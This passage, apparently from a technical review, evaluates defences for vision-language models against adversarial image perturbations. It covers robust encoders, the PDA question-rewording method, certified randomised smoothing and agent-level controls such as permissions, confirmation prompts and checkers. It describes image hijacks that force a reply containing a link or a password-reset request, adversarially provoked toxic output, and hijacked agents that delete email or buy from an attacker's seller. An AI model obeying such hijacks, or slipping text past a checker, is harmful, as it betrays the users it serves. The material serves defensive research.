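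Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on this test. Their developers had trained them adversarially on image–text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet. Four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. The researchers built VLMs with both AdvXL encoders and one of the ImageNet encoders, and the ranking held. They tested only three encoders both ways, so this is limited evidence that the test predicts how well an encoder will do in a VLM.

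The main comparison used an attack within 8/255 that tries several correct answers in turn, then attacks the surviving pictures again with greater precision. The table gives average scores for two captioning sets and four question sets, with 500 pictures from each. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the wording matches human captions, and ordinary LLaVA averages about 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
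|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100 | 1 | 55% | 0% |
| FARE | Fine-tuned CLIP | 88 | 13 | 49% | 14% |
| Sim-CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | 86 | 11 | 46% | 13% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54 | 7 | 37% | 10% |
| AdvXL-G | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 86 | 34 | 46% | 22% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pairs only | 96 | 42 | 52% | 26% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pairs, then the VLM itself | 92 | 43 | 49% | 30% |

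AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and basic design as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so its advantage does not come from extra capacity. Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images and text together is the critical factor. Their results support the combination but can't separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the study included no encoder adversarially trained on images alone at web scale.

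A weak attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. When the attack used only one correct answer per picture, FARE's captions scored 39, three times the 13 they scored under the stronger attack, and ordinary LLaVA still got 12 per cent of its answers right.

In the last row of the table, the researchers also trained the connector and language model on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. They had to keep the encoder fixed during this stage, because letting it change lowered the caption score under attack from 43 to 35. The same training on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP cut its clean caption score from 100 to 55 and its clean accuracy from 55 to 37 per cent, while its scores under the strong attack stayed near zero. Apparently, a language model cannot learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker can change almost arbitrarily.

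These encoders have weaknesses that do not appear in the averages. On questions about text in photographs, clean accuracy fell from 43 per cent with CLIP to 39 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L and 23 per cent with AdvXL-G, which would matter for an agent that reads screens. AdvXLCLIP-L also performed poorly under some ordinary image disturbances. Its caption score fell by 61 per cent from the mildest to the strongest simulated fog, compared with 14 per cent for CLIP. For reduced contrast, the drops were 95 per cent for AdvXLCLIP-L and 31 per cent for CLIP.

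Pairing a robust encoder with an ordinary one does not avoid the trade-off between robustness and performance on clean images, because an attacker can attack the ordinary encoder. LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and CLIP performed as well on clean images as LLaVA with CLIP alone. Under the simpler attack, however, its average score on captioning and text reading was 8, compared with 43 for LLaVA with AdvXL-G alone.

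The test closest to an image hijack used 25 photographs and three target sentences, including a web link and a request to reset a password. After 10,000 attack steps per image, LLaVA with CLIP produced the target sentence almost every time. With FARE, it resisted some of these attacks at 4/255 but few at 8/255, while both versions with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most of them. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and each image only had to work with a captioning request.

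At 16/255, the robust models also produced less toxic text when the researchers combined adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke it. The number of toxic replies fell from 573 with CLIP to 274 with FARE and 196 with the model in the last row of the table. At 128/255, a highly visible change, there were more toxic replies with FARE (626) than with CLIP (541), and 261 with the last model. The study gives no figures for clean images, so it is unclear how many of these replies the prompts alone would have caused.

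### Asking the question in several ways

Xu and colleagues' defence, PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation), changes the user's question and leaves the picture and the model alone. A text-only language model rewords the question five times and splits each version into three simpler questions. For "Is the man beside the red car holding an umbrella?", these might be whether there is a red car, whether a man is next to it and what is in his hand. The VLM answers all fifteen questions. The text model then combines each set of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the resulting five gives the final answer. Because the text model never sees the picture, the perturbation cannot affect the questions it writes.

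The table shows accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 2/255. ImageNet-D is a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in unusual settings, and TeCoA is another adversarially trained version of CLIP.

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 45% | 63% | 25% |
| JPEG | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| Random changes | – | 70% | – | 55% |
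| TeCoA | 79% | 69% | 61% | 57% |
| FARE | 83% | 70% | 64% | 51% |
| PDA | 87% | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| PDA and random changes | – | 80% | – | 67% |

PDA did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures here, and it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet-D by 13 points. Some of its gain under attack may therefore come from better questions. It did less well on captions, where its similarity score under attack was 0.77, against 0.75 with no defence and 0.81 with FARE.

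The attack in these tests was probably weak. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the undefended model's accuracy on VQA-v2 only from 45 to 39 per cent, whereas the strongest attack that Malik and colleagues used reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero on the same dataset at 8/255. PDA's accuracy of 72 per cent at that budget may be due as much to the weak attack as to the defence.

Xu and colleagues did let the attacker adapt. PDA's accuracy on VQA-v2 fell to 72 per cent when they optimised images over many rewordings of the question, 70 per cent over many ways of splitting it, and 74 per cent over both at once. The combined attack should have done the most damage because it matches the real defence most closely, but it did the least, which again suggests a weak search.

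None of these attacks was designed to force a specific reply. PDA works if the perturbation fails for some of the wordings, but the images in *Attention Hijacking* forced the same sentence in response to most unrelated questions. If all fifteen answers contain the attacker's sentence, a vote will select it. The text model might detect that the replies do not fit the questions, but that would need a separate test.

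Asking fifteen questions also slows down each answer. On a larger LLaVA model, an answer took 15.5 seconds with the full method and 4.5 seconds without it. A version that only rewords the question five times and counts votes took 5.5 seconds. On the smaller LLaVA, this version raised accuracy under attack from 47 to 58 per cent on VQA-v2 and from 27 to 57 per cent on ImageNet-D.

PDA can also protect commercial models. It raised the accuracy of versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini by 5 to 10 points when Xu and colleagues tested them on adversarial images made using LLaVA. They don't report these models' accuracy on clean images, so some of the gain may not come from resisting the attack.

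### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, so its guarantee does not depend on how well an attacker searches. Randomised smoothing is the most practical certified method for large models, and Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to VLMs in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*.

The program adds normally distributed noise to the picture many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common result. A small change to the original picture barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change the vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning result has probability $p_A$ above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

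$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

If $\sigma$ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the winner gets 90 per cent of the votes, then $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length 12.2, which is 38 times the length the guarantee covers. If the change is spread evenly, the guarantee covers only about 0.2/255 per value, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Even with 99.9 per cent of the votes, certifying the full 8/255 this way would take noise several times larger than the whole range of pixel values. The guarantee is more useful against changes to a handful of pixels.

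Nobody can measure $p_A$ exactly, so the program counts votes and uses a lower bound. If all 100 noisy copies agree, the bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies in agreement, the radius is 3.2σ. Using a hundred times as many copies roughly doubles the radius, which helps explain why Seferis and colleagues find that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number can be enough.

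Free text also makes votes harder to count. A classifier's votes fall into a few classes, but a VLM might answer "a red car" for one noisy copy and "the car is red" for another. If every distinct string counts as its own class, the votes are split so widely that no answer wins a majority. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model to label the answers harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's fixed list of actions, or group those with the same meaning.

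The second model can make mistakes. If it mislabels answers in either direction at rate $\epsilon_o$, and $\bar{q}$ is the lower bound from its counts, the bound on the true probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\bar{q} - \epsilon_o}{1 - 2\epsilon_o}$$

With $\bar{q}$ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5 per cent, $\bar{p}$ is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can safely ignore the errors and use 0.9, as long as the error rate is below one half. Their conclusion assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. If only 40 per cent of replies are harmless, and the second model passes all of these plus 40 per cent of the harmful ones, it will count 64 per cent as harmless, and the system may certify the wrong result.

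The certificate also covers only the category the reply is sorted into. Guaranteeing that a reply stays "harmless" does not stop an attacker from making it false or adding an advertisement. The certificate also does not protect the original model when it answers only once, without the noise and the vote.

A certified defence against an attacker who controls both the image and the text needs a joint certificate. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove that separate guarantees for image and text do not guarantee robustness when both change. Two changes that are each too small to flip the result alone may flip it together. Their method jointly covers a chosen number of altered tokens and a chosen length of image perturbation.

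They apply it to a safety filter that decides whether a picture and its text are unsafe in combination. To make unsafe inputs harder to disguise, the filter can raise an alarm when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a low threshold $\tau$ instead of one half. For changes to the picture alone, the radius is then

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $\tau$ = 0.1, this doubles the radius in the earlier example to 0.64. False alarms are likely to increase, because the filter now flags a harmless input once just a tenth of the votes go against it.

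### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The remaining defences limit what an attack can do once it has worked. Delattre and colleagues list controlling an agent's capabilities among the existing defences against malicious instructions. For example, if an assistant that describes pictures has no permission to send email, an image that makes it write a valid email request still can't get the email sent. Permissions have to be narrow to be useful. In the *AgentHijack* tests, the user's own task required a terminal, so blocking the terminal would have stopped both the task and the attack. Allowing only a short list of commands might have stopped only the attack.

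A confirmation request lets the user stop an action that the permissions allow. The surrounding software has to generate the request and show the actual recipient, text or price, because a fooled model could describe the action falsely. Requests also have to be rare enough that people read them. Trail of Bits recommended confirmation after its attack on Gemini CLI.

A checker, which is a separate program or language model, can do some of this work without interrupting the user. It receives the user's request and the proposed action but never the image. If someone asks what breed a dog is and the assistant proposes to delete all email, the mismatch is obvious without the photograph. The perturbation can't affect the checker directly, but the hijacked model writes the proposed action and could include text designed to make the checker approve it. Passing on only the tool's name and strictly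 formatted arguments, without the model's explanation, leaves less room for such text.

The checker is also limited because it cannot see the image. If the user says "email the address on this flyer", it cannot tell whether the model read the address correctly. It can learn even less from a click at a pair of coordinates, unless other software reports which button is there. In the shopping attacks by Han and colleagues, the user wanted a carpet and the agent bought one, so the purchase matched the request even though the attacker had chosen the seller.

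| Harm | Control that can limit it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or sending email | Permissions, confirmation, a checker | A wrong detail in an email the user asked for |
| Leaking words in a web address | Loading pictures only from approved sites | Leaks through an approved site |
| Buying the wrong product | A spending limit, confirmation with the product's name | A similar product that the user does not examine |
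| Very long replies | An output cap | Extra cost up to the cap |
| False or slanted answers | None of these | All of it |

Blocking tool calls doesn't protect against false or slanted answers, because the answer itself does the harm. A user who asks whether a share price looks promising, for example, may act on what the assistant says. Protection depends instead on the encoder's robustness, on comparing answers, or on checking the claim against a source other than the image.
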